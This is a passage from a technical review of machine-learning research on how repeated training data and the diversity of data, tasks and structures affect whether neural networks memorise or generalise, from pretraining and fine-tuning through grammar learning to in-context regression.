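Much of the damage was reversible. In the most extreme case, with 90 per cent repeated data, a model's effective size fell by a factor of 73. After further training on unrepeated Python code, the gap in effective size between it and a model trained on Python from scratch was a factor of 1.6. The model also soon forgot the text it had memorised. Hernandez and colleagues measured only loss, not performance on practical tasks, and did not test whether dropout, weight decay or early stopping would have prevented the harm.

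### Repeats and training length are different variables

Every model in that study trained on 100 billion tokens, so the small models saw far more tokens per parameter than the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with token budgets proportional to model size, usually 20 tokens per parameter. Repeated documents again made up 10 per cent of training. The harm still peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, but the peak was lower, with test loss between 1 and 4.2 per cent above that of a model trained without repetition.

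The most harmful combination of subset size and repetitions depended on model size. A model with 34 million parameters did worst with about 50,000 tokens shown 1,400 times, and a model with 344 million parameters did worst with about 4.5 million tokens shown 155 times. The most harmful subset was therefore about ninety times as large for a model with ten times as many parameters.

A small rise in loss can waste a lot of computation. At its worst, the largest model did only as well as a run without repetition would with 67 per cent of the computation. Because computation in this comparison grows with the square of model size, this is equivalent to using a model about 18 per cent smaller, trained on about 18 per cent fewer tokens. The 67 per cent figure relies on a curve fitted to only six runs, so Chudnovsky and colleagues are more confident that the peak exists than about exactly how much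 computation it wastes.

They also varied training length from a quarter to four times the usual amount, and the most harmful number of repeats stayed about the same. If short training and low diversity were interchangeable, a sixteenfold change in length should have shifted that number more.

The peak does not seem to be specific to transformers, since Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced it in linear regression. Their regression model is given only some of the features that determine the answer, so the hidden features act like noise. This noise partly cancels out across ten different examples, so its sum has ten times the variance of a single example's noise, but in ten copies of the same example the noise is identical and the variance is a hundred times that of one. The model therefore fits the noise in a repeated example as if it were a real pattern. If there are only a few repeated examples,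 it can fit them without disturbing much else.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, ran a more practical test of whether a short run can stand in for low diversity. They mixed web text with WikiText, about 117 million tokens from high-quality Wikipedia articles, and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on new Wikipedia text. They wanted to predict the best mixture for a long run from a run with about a sixteenth as many tokens.

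A short run on the whole of WikiText repeated each article far fewer times than the long run. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the predicted share of web text was then wrong by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Zhou and colleagues also cut WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, which kept the number of repeats the same as in the long run, the error fell to 0.10. Short training reproduced the long run's behaviour only when the data was also less diverse. The exception was the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, for which matching the repeats made the prediction worse.

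### How much repetition a model tolerates

Training on a whole data set several times is now common, because good text is scarce. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that about four passes over a data set do almost no harm compared with training on fresh text. More recent studies show that this number depends on the text, the model and the training method.

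Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, added a fixed set of specialised text to a much larger amount of web text and repeated only the specialised text. Test loss on the specialised subject was lowest after 5 to 6 repeats for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. The best number of repeats was higher for text the models could predict well. Li and colleagues suggest that such text contains less noise, so a model can learn from it for longer before it starts to fit the noise.

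Each extra repeat in that experiment also replaced some web text with specialised text, so those figures do not mean that five repeats are better than five times as much fresh text. When Li and colleagues kept the share of specialised text fixed, more unique text always gave a lower loss. For mathematics, showing a quarter of the text four times raised the loss only slightly. For Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply beyond two repeats. Loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed when the mathematical text was repeated up to four times, so mild repetition did not cause the broad damage that Hernandez and colleagues found at around 100 repeats.

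#### Larger models and sparse models

Whether larger models tolerate more repetition depends on whether the amount of training data grows with the model. Li and colleagues found that the best number of repeats falls with model size if every model trains on the same amount of data, but rises slightly if larger models get more data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) similarly reports that, with equal numbers of training tokens per parameter, heavy repetition of part of the data harmed a model with 185 million parameters less than one with 45 million. A larger model is therefore more vulnerable to a small data set mainly because the data set is small relative to the model.

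Model size may affect which examples count as distinct. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), two texts with the same meaning change a more capable model during training much as two exact copies would. The same data set could therefore have less variety for a large model than for a small one.

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the number of parameters a model has from the number it uses for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into many "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. With 80 million parameters in use, dense models could repeat their data about 8 times with little harm, while mixture-of-experts models began to perform worse at 4. The mixture-of-experts models still outperformed the dense ones up to 16 repeats, but did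 worse at 32.

The response to repetition depended more on a model's total number of parameters than on the number in use. A dense model with 200 million parameters responded about as strongly as mixture-of-experts models with 158 and 244 million parameters in total, although those used only 80 million at once. The amount that dense models memorised also grew quickly with size. A model with 80 million parameters brought its training loss below 0.01 on about 3 million distinct tokens repeated 512 times. A model with 200 million did so on about 25 million distinct tokens repeated 160 times.

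Low diversity and large size together favour memorising, as in Song and Ye's experiments on modular division. This is a problem for any claim that treats low diversity and small size as the same kind of limit.

#### Training method

Memorising also depends on how researchers train the model. Jha and colleagues found that strong dropout greatly reduced the harm from heavy repetition and let mixture-of-experts models outperform dense ones at 64 repeats. Changing weight decay between 0.05 and 0.4 made no clear difference. No method they tried made repeated data as good as the same amount of unique data.

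In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studied how low test loss can get with a billion unique tokens and no limit on computation. With batches of 512 sequences, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached its lowest test loss, 3.124, after 8 passes through the data. With batches of 64, it kept improving for 20 passes and reached 2.977. For a model with 153 million parameters, smaller batches raised the best number of passes from 40 to 112.

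Smaller batches give noisier estimates of the gradient, which probably makes it harder to fit the details of individual texts. They also mean many more updates. The best run with batches of 64 took about 76,000 steps, compared with about 3,800 for the best run with batches of 512. The run with batches of 64 did better on new text, even though it trained for more steps and more epochs. But reducing the batch size further, to 16, led to a lower training loss and a higher test loss.

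Min then adapted the training method to repeated data by joining documents into different sequences on every pass, using the same weights to read and predict tokens, and applying weight decay to those weights. This raised the best number of passes to 32 for the larger model and 240 for the smaller one. Joining the documents differently adds some variety without new text, and it helped most with large batches. The point at which a model starts to memorise at the expense of new text therefore depends on the training method as well as the number of distinct tokens.

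### When repetition improves reasoning

In all these pretraining experiments, unique text was at least as good as the same amount of repeated text. Fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, can work better with repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on long worked solutions written by other models. Every run in the main comparison had 51,200 updates, with one example per update, so a run could use 51,200 examples once or 400 examples 128 times.

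They tested the models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. Olmo3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. The average scores for three models were:

| Passes | Distinct examples | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicted correctly | Olmo3-7B score | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-4B score |
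|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B stopped improving at about the point where it had fully memorised its training solutions. The two Qwen models got worse with further repetition, but still did better after 128 passes than after one. Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the step size that worked best for a single pass, so the comparison did not favour repetition.

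As the number of passes rose, Olmo3-7B's loss on new worked solutions went up considerably, which is the usual warning sign of overfitting, but its scores on the reasoning tests improved. Solving a problem is evidently a different ability from predicting the exact wording of someone else's solution.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage in a 14-billion-parameter model. Both training runs used 640 steps and the same batch size. The model scored 61.7 per cent on AIME 2024 after eight passes over 2,500 examples, and 48.0 per cent after one pass over 20,000. On one test of truthfulness, the single pass was slightly better.

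More distinct examples still helped when the number of passes was the same. Eight passes over all 20,000 examples gave 66.0 per cent, again in 640 steps, though that run used batches eight times as large and so processed eight times as many examples. Repetition seems to help more than variety when there isn't enough training for both.

#### Unfinished answers

A large part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues let each model write up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and an answer that had not finished by then could not count as correct. Averaged over the tests, Olmo3-7B finished only 24 per cent of its answers after a single pass, but about 89 per cent after 32 passes. For GPQA, they also counted how many of the finished answers were right:

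| Passes | Answers finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Accuracy tripled across all answers but did not improve among finished ones. If the model trained for one pass had finished every answer and been right 43 per cent of the time, it would have beaten the model trained for 16 passes. On this evidence, repetition mainly taught the model to finish its reasoning.

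That may be too dismissive, because the finished answers are not a random sample. A model that rarely finishes probably does so on easier questions, where its accuracy should be higher. The model trained for 16 passes answered almost every question, including the hard ones, with nearly the same accuracy, so its reasoning may have improved as well. Settling this would require making both models answer the same questions and comparing their accuracy.

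Ren and colleagues saw a related change during training. Early in a run, their models wrote very long responses and kept exploring approaches that led nowhere, but later responses were shorter and more accurate. Performance on several tests outside mathematics fell at first and then rose above its starting level, so after a short run, fine-tuning could appear to have harmed general ability. Clear signs of overfitting appeared mainly when they doubled the number of passes to 16, doubled the step size and never reduced it.

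#### What the model knew beforehand

The 400 examples were also only a tiny part of Olmo3-7B's training data, which was still diverse overall because the model had already trained on a huge and varied collection of text. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already had instead of teaching it new ones. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which fits this explanation.

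Ren and colleagues found further support by fine-tuning models on long worked solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. Qwen3-14B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent, although the game covers very little of the mathematics that the competition requires. InternLM2.5-20B, which started much weaker at mathematics, rose only from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent. The models seem to have learned habits, such as checking results and going back after a mistake, that helped only a model with enough knowledge to use them.

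Prior knowledge can't explain every benefit of repetition. The networks in *Emergent properties with repeated examples* had no pretraining, and they still learned mathematical problems better from small repeated sets. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) attributes the faster learning from small data sets to biases in the sample, meaning chance patterns that a larger data set would average out.

### Memorised text and general ability

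The amount of text to memorise may help explain why repetition was so harmful in pretraining but not here. Kopiczko and colleagues left out solutions longer than 10,000 tokens, so 400 of them contain at most 4 million tokens, or one for every 1,750 parameters of Olmo3-7B. The 800-million-parameter model that Hernandez and colleagues trained did worst with one repeated token for every 8 parameters. Olmo3-7B could probably memorise its examples without losing much else. The comparison is rough, because fine-tuning started from a trained model and repeated all of its data, while pretraining repeated only a tenth.

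A model can memorise its training tokens and still generalise. In pretraining, models that memorised repeated text became worse at copying new text. But in fine-tuning, Olmo3-7B predicted every training token correctly and still solved more than twice as many new problems as it did after a single pass, when it had memorised much less.

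## Variety of content and the learning of rules

The experiments on repetition varied the number of distinct texts, but a data set can contain many distinct texts and still have little variety. Fifty thousand sentences built like "My unicorn loves her rabbit" can all use different words, but they give a network only one sentence structure to learn from.

### Two rules for forming a question

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied this kind of variety with English grammar. In their main task, a network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as *does*, to the front. A word-order rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. A tree rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so the network has to work out how the parts of the sentence fit together. The two rules agree on some sentences and come apart on others:

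| Statement | Word-order rule | Tree rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

Every question in the training data was like the one in the top row, so the questions alone did not establish which rule was right. Qin and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences like the one in the bottom row. A network scores 100 per cent on these if it uses the tree rule, 0 per cent if it uses the word-order rule, and about 25 per cent if it uses neither.

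Qin and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on sets of 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements that the networks only had to copy. They kept the questions the same and changed the statements to vary complexity and diversity separately. Complexity, in their sense, depends on centre-embedded clauses, which come between a subject and its verb, as in "the keys that open the cupboards are here". Diversity is the number of distinct syntax trees, meaning sentence structures regardless of the words that fill them.

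The complexity of the training data determined which rule the networks learned. Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks per data set, each with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. None of the 50 learned the tree rule when the data had no centre-embedded statements, but the networks strongly favoured it when all the statements were centre-embedded. Qin and colleagues explain that word order is enough to predict the next word in a simple sentence, where the verb comes straight after its subject, but keeping track of the structure is more efficient when a clause of unpredictable length separates them.

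Diversity determined whether the networks learned any rule. When all 50,000 copied statements were centre-embedded but shared fewer than five distinct trees, the networks memorised. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 trees, and with 50 or more the networks reliably learned the tree rule.

#### What the networks memorised

The networks trained on data with little diversity had not stored individual sentences. Qin and colleagues trained some of them on copied statements that all had the same tree, then tested them on sentences whose trees resembled it to varying degrees. The networks applied the tree rule correctly to new sentences with the same or a similar structure, but did no better than chance on very different structures. With five trees in training, accuracy no longer depended on similarity.

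These networks had therefore memorised a structure, much as a network can store a whole task. Ordinary test data would not have revealed this memorisation, because all the networks scored 100 per cent on new questions of the kind they had trained on.

#### The unstable middle

To measure instability, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change in accuracy from one test to the next:

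TV = (1/*N*) Σ |*Aₜ* − *Aₜ*₋₁|

where *Aₜ* is the accuracy at test *t* and *N* is the number of tests. A run of 300,000 steps has 150 tests. If accuracy rises once from 0 to 100 per cent and stays there, the average change is about 0.7 percentage points. If it swings between 20 and 80 per cent at every test, the average is 60 points.

At moderate data diversity, accuracy on the sentences that separate the two rules swung back and forth in many runs, while accuracy on the type of question used in training stayed perfect. The final results also differed between random seeds. Whether such a data set leads to memorising or generalising therefore depends on the seed and on the step at which training stops.

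High diversity does not guarantee the right rule either. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues made 99 per cent of the copied statements simple and 1 per cent, or 500 statements, centre-embedded, and varied the number of trees among those 500. With few trees, the networks again memorised structures, and with many they learned the word-order rule. They applied it consistently to new sentences and got every sentence like the one in the bottom row wrong.

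#### Stopping early gives a different failure

In the same task, a short run on the original data, which mixed simple and centre-embedded statements, left every network using the word-order rule. All of them scored 0 per cent on the separating sentences at about the time their training loss levelled off. They began to use the tree rule only with further training, and many then went through large swings in accuracy.

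Short training and low diversity both prevented networks from learning the tree rule, but only low diversity did so by making them memorise. Networks trained briefly learned a simple rule that was wrong, while those trained on too few trees had no rule for unfamiliar structures. This fits the finding that networks learn something close to a linear classifier before anything more complicated, and it is a clear exception to the similarity that Vaintrob described.

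### More kinds of phrase, not more sentences

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) separates variety from quantity more directly. It uses COGS, a data set for translating English sentences into logical formulas. In training, noun phrases containing a preposition appear only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but in one test they appear as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Small transformers almost always fail this test, and earlier researchers had concluded that the architecture is bad at generalising to new structures.

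Moisio and colleagues suspected the data instead. A network that has met very few kinds of noun phrase has little reason to treat them as one category whose members can all be subjects or objects. Their measure, type diversity, is the number of ways the grammar can build a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way of building a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" counts as another. They added new kinds of phrase to the training data one after another, keeping all the earlier additions, and trained 12 networks each time:

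| Added to the training data | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| the same kind of phrase as objects | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| adjectives | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| relative clauses | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| plurals | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| verb tenses | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% | 1.9 |

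The top row is a control, for which Moisio and colleagues made the original data 60 per cent larger by swapping words in existing sentences, to match the size of the most varied data set. Accuracy went from 2.1 to 1.7 per cent, so extra sentences with familiar structures did not help. Verb tenses also made little difference, as one would expect if only variety in noun phrases matters for this test. The additions are cumulative, so the table does not show how much each would have helped by itself.

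Networks with different seeds varied most in the middle of the table. This resembles the unstable middle that Qin and colleagues found. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because an average close to 0 or 100 per cent leaves little room for variation.

### When variety is spread too thinly

More variety does not always help if the size of the data set is fixed. Moisio and colleagues created 120 versions of SCAN, a data set in which networks translate commands such as "run left twice" into sequences of actions. Nearly all the versions were about the same size, but they contained different numbers of verbs and phrase structures. The researchers tested the networks on longer commands containing *jump*, which had appeared only by itself in the training data.

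When the training data contained ten extra verbs, adding 90 new kinds of verb phrase raised accuracy on *jump* from 3 to 14 per cent. When the data contained 90 extra verbs, adding the same 90 kinds of verb phrase lowered accuracy from 93 to 76 per cent, because the networks already had enough verbs to learn how verbs behave and the added structures left fewer examples of each kind.

The effect can be much larger if every new item brings its own rule. Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on records of actions in artificial worlds. Each type of action, such as picking up a block, is allowed only under certain conditions and changes the world in a certain way. When the number of action types rose from 5 to 20, with the number of training steps and examples held fixed, the model's accuracy at identifying allowed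 actions fell from 88.1 to 65.1 per cent. On 200 fixed questions about the outcomes of five actions that all the models had trained on, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 47.7 per cent.

More varied examples, by contrast, improved accuracy. Long and colleagues kept the action types the same but took the training records from 1,600 different starting examples instead of 50. Accuracy at identifying allowed actions rose from 39.0 to 61.8 per cent in the same number of training steps, even though the model trained on each example fewer times. The model improved on 12 of 13 planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order.

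"Diversity" can therefore mean more examples of the same rules, which make the rules easier to learn, or more rules, which make each one harder to learn in a run of fixed length. The new noun phrases in COGS helped because they all follow one rule, that any noun phrase can be a subject or an object. A new action in the artificial worlds gives the network little information about when the other actions are allowed. Long and colleagues call the number of action types complexity, but this is a different kind of complexity because it belongs to the task and not to the network or its training.

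#### A case where variety increased copying

In one experiment, more variety led to more memorising. Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, trained networks to generate three-dimensional objects from written descriptions, using training sets of equal size that covered 16, 32, 64 or 100 classes of object. They compared each generated shape with the most similar training shape, and did the same for real shapes held out of training. A network has memorised if its shapes are, on the whole, closer to the training set than the held-out shapes are. By this measure, memorising increased moderately between 16 and 100 classes.

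The average class in the most varied set had about a sixth as many shapes as in the least varied set. A general rule about lamps therefore applies to far fewer training examples, while storing one particular lamp is as useful as before. On Vaintrob's efficiency argument, this favours storing over learning the rule more than before. Pu and colleagues do not test this explanation. They also found that more detailed descriptions led to more copying, and they suggest a similar reason, that fewer training shapes match each description.

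Pu and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 images found that more variety improved generalisation, the opposite of their own result. They give more weight to their result because the earlier experiment used at most 2,000 images from a narrow data set. However, their own experiment used only one family of networks, and the classes they added were less common and may differ from the first 16 in other ways. Their result shows that low diversity does not always favour memorising, but it does not show that the reverse is common.

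### Variety takes time to pay off

If a training run of fixed length includes too few examples of each kind, a longer run might fix the problem. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, varied both diversity and training time to test this. They trained small four-layer transformers on artificial text containing 100 facts. Each fact is a pair of symbols, which could stand for a country and its capital, and the network has to produce the second symbol after the first has appeared. The rest of the text comes from one of ten templates. A template sets where the two symbols go and which filler symbols tend to follow one another.

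Diversity here is the share of the ten templates in which each fact appears during training. Behnia and colleagues varied it from 0.1 (one template per fact) to 0.9 (nine templates), then tested each fact in the remaining templates. Every fact and every template appears about equally often in training at all levels of diversity, so only the combinations change.

When the number of training steps is fixed, more diverse data means fewer repetitions of each combination of fact and template. At 64 sequences per step, a network processes 192,000 sequences in 3,000 steps. With one template per fact, there are 100 combinations, and each appears about 1,920 times. With nine templates per fact, there are 900 combinations, and each appears only about 213 times.

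After about 3,000 steps, recall in new templates was best at intermediate diversity. By 4,000 steps the networks with high diversity were improving, and by 16,000 they had overtaken those with low diversity. When the position of the facts varied between templates, the outcomes were roughly as follows:

| Templates per fact | About 3,000 steps | About 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| one | good recall in familiar templates, poor in new ones | good recall in familiar templates, poor in new ones |
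| nine | poor recall in both | good recall in both |

Training time and diversity are clearly not interchangeable in this experiment. Cutting training short can cancel the benefit of diversity, so the best amount of variety depends on how long the network will train. After the short run with nine templates, the network fails even in familiar templates, which means that it has not memorised the facts or learned them in any other form. Testing only new templates would not distinguish this failure from memorising.

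Longer training could not make up for a severe lack of variety either, although it could make up for a few missing equations in the permutation task that Power and colleagues used. With one or two templates per fact, recall in new templates generally stayed poor for all 30,000 steps. The exception was a set of templates that all put the facts in the same two positions. A network can then find the facts by position, and low diversity delayed good recall only slightly.

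Behnia and colleagues repeated the experiment with one-layer and ten-layer networks. Deeper networks learned faster but still failed to recall facts in new templates when diversity was very low. Low diversity differs from small size in that adding layers does not undo it.

#### Retraining the last layer

A network might fail to recall facts in new templates because its earlier layers produce poor features (internal descriptions of the text) or because its last layer makes poor use of good ones. To tell these apart, Behnia and colleagues took a network trained with one template per fact, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch with nine templates per fact. Recall in new templates barely improved, so the features were inadequate.

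Behnia and colleagues also tried the reverse. They took a network trained with nine templates per fact, froze its features and retrained the last layer with only one template per fact. The network recalled the facts perfectly in new templates. Good features can therefore still work after training on narrow data if that training cannot change them. When they let the whole network continue training on the narrow data, its performance in new templates declined. Similarly, in the ungrokking experiments, a network lost a rule it had already learned after further training on too few sums.

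The slow start at high diversity had a different cause, which seems to be the training of the last layer. When Behnia and colleagues gave a new network a last layer copied from a well-trained one, it learned the facts at about the same speed whatever the diversity. For networks with one template per fact, copying the last layer was not enough. Their recall improved only when Behnia and colleagues also copied an earlier component, either the representations of the input symbols or the attention patterns, so too little variety held back a different part of the network than too little time did.

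### Variety and interpretable features

The effect of variety on features also matters to interpretability researchers because it may determine whether they can understand a network at all. In 2020, researchers studied networks trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and saws. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that networks tend to develop features people can understand at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level.

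The game builds each level by arranging a small stock of images in a new layout. Because the arrangement of objects such as coins and saws varied, the researchers could find clear features for them. Features for finer visual details seemed to be mostly memorised combinations of colours, since the game contains only a handful of visual patterns. One agent can evidently generalise about layouts and memorise appearances at the same time, so anyone who attributes a result to "low data diversity" has to specify which aspect of the data lacks variety.

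The researchers tested the idea by training agents on different numbers of levels. Two of them judged how many of each agent's eight main features made sense. These are averages over two agents and, for the last column, both judges:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

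All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time was left in each, and its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

The judgements were very noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the agents got better at new levels without becoming easier to interpret. Adding variety to the game's images did not produce clearer visual features either, possibly because the agent could still play well using simple visual shortcuts. The researchers regarded the hypothesis as largely unproven.

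#### A later test with colours and shapes

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested a related idea more exactly. They trained image networks to identify two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and varied how many combinations of the two appeared in training. They then measured whether the network's internal representation of an object was the sum of one part for each property, rather than asking people to judge the features.

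If representations add up in this way, a network can handle a combination it has never met. The representation *u* of a blue circle follows from those of three other objects:

*u*(blue circle) = *u*(blue square) + *u*(red circle) − *u*(red square)

Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representations are perfectly additive and the parts are independent, two combinations for each colour and each shape are enough to identify the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

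The networks developed such features only when the training data were much more varied. With less than about 10 per cent of the combinations in the training data, their features did not reliably distinguish even the individual properties, and accuracy on new combinations was no better than chance. Between 25 and 75 per cent, the features contained the necessary information but were not yet strongly additive, and accuracy was 60 to 80 per cent. Above 75 per cent, the additive pattern accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in the representations, and accuracy passed 90 per cent on most of the data sets. These accuracies are somewhat inflated, because Uselis and colleagues used the test data to choose the best point in each training run.

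They also report that with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on new combinations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each colour appeared with only one shape. If every red object was a square, the network could not have learned from any number of images which property was the colour. The comparison between different numbers of combinations is more informative, and it supports the "only if" half of the diversity hypothesis. A network with additive features needs 20 of the 100 combinations to work out the others, but a network that starts from random weights may need more than 75 to develop those features.

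## Number of tasks and in-context learning

In-context learning means working out a new task from examples in the input, without any change to the network's weights. For example, a language model might receive three English words with their Italian translations, then a fourth English word to translate. During training, a network can learn a general method for working out tasks. It can also memorise its training tasks and use the examples only to recognise which one the input contains. With small transformers and artificial tasks, researchers can set the number of tasks and the length of training independently, which makes this a good setting for testing whether short training behaves like low diversity.

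### Storing regression tasks and working them out

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. A task is a list of eight weights, *w*. The network's input is a series of up to 16 pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a list of eight random numbers and *y* is their sum weighted by *w*, plus noise. The network has to predict each *y* from its *x* and the pairs before it.

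Before training, they drew *M* tasks at random from a normal distribution and fixed them. Every training sequence used one of these tasks with new inputs and new noise, so the network was trained on the same tasks repeatedly but never on the same sequence twice. Afterwards they tested the network on both the training tasks and new tasks from the same distribution.

The best possible prediction depends on what one assumes about the task. The memorising predictor assumes that it is one of the *M* training tasks. It gives task *i* a weight proportional to

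exp(−Σ (*yⱼ* − *wᵢ*·*xⱼ*)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the earlier pairs and σ² is the variance of the noise (0.25 here), and then averages the *M* tasks using these weights. The generalising predictor assumes that the task could be any task from the normal distribution. This leads to ridge regression, with a penalty equal to the noise variance:

*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

where *X* contains the earlier inputs, *y* the earlier answers, and *I* is the identity matrix.

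Suppose each task is a single slope and the training tasks have slopes of 1 and 3. If the true slope is 1 and the input contains one example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, the memorising predictor estimates 1.001 and the generalising predictor 0.8. If the true slope is 1.5 and the input contains ten examples with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1.5, the memorising predictor estimates 1.00 and the generalising predictor 1.46. The memorising predictor needs fewer examples for a training task, but for any other task, more examples only move its estimate closer to the nearest training slope.

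### The threshold number of tasks

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained matched the memorising predictor. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor would have done. Their training loss was then higher than it could have been, since the memorising predictor has the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks.

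To locate the change, the researchers gave the network more sequences per task without adding tasks, first by enlarging the batches and then by doubling the number of steps. The extra training brought the network closer to the memorising predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), and closer to ridge regression when it was above. Even the standard run of 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step included about 3,900 sequences for each of 32,768 tasks, so the network had plenty of opportunity to memorise them.

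Doubling the batch size had nearly the same effect as doubling the number of steps, so "training time" in this experiment is best understood as the number of sequences the network processes.

A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained it for up to 2 million steps. With few tasks, it first approached ridge regression and later moved towards the memorising predictor. The number of steps it took to get closest to ridge regression grew roughly as *M*^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks about doubled it. With more than about 1,000 tasks, the network was still approaching ridge regression when the run ended. Stopping early therefore gave a more general solution when there were few tasks, and didn't change which solution the network was approaching when there were more than about 1,000.

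The effect of network size was also evidence against Vaintrob's claim. Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold number of tasks it needed to generalise. Widening the larger network had no effect, perhaps because it already had spare capacity. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

A network above the threshold does better on new tasks than a blurred memory of its training tasks can explain. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each task in the memorising predictor with a cloud of similar tasks and choosing the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this smoothed predictor.

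#### More weights per task

The threshold rose with the number of weights in a task, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks at 8 weights to 2¹⁵ at 16 and 2¹⁶ at 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities evenly, which is exponential in the number of weights.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a threshold of this kind mathematically for a simplified transformer with one attention layer. They measured how much larger its error is on new tasks than on training tasks. Let *d* be the number of weights in a task, and κ the number of training tasks divided by *d*. When *d* is very large, the input contains many examples and training data are plentiful, this gap is

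(1 − κ)(1 + *cρ*/(1 + *ρ*)) if κ < 1, and 0 if κ > 1

where *ρ* is the variance of the noise and *c* is a constant that depends on the amount of training data relative to the length of the input. Without noise, a model with 100 weights per task would have a gap of 0.5 after training on 50 tasks and no gap after training on 100. Fewer than *d* tasks leave some directions that no training task covers.

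The predicted threshold grows in proportion to *d*, as it does in the experiments, but its size is wrong. At 8 weights, the formula would give a threshold of 8 tasks, about two thousand times too low. The simplified model cannot compute the exponential weights that the memorising predictor needs, so it cannot store a long list of tasks and look them up. The theory also describes the best-fitting parameters rather than the course of training, and a few steps of the derivation are heuristic, though they match simulations closely.

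All these results concern new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the simplified model to test tasks from a different distribution. When the test tasks depended mainly on directions that varied little in training, adding training tasks could increase the error. The extra tasks teach the model more exactly what the training tasks have in common, which can hurt when the test tasks do not share it.

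### A map of training time and task diversity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, examined training time and task diversity together in three settings, each with its own memorising and generalising predictors:

| Setting | A task | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
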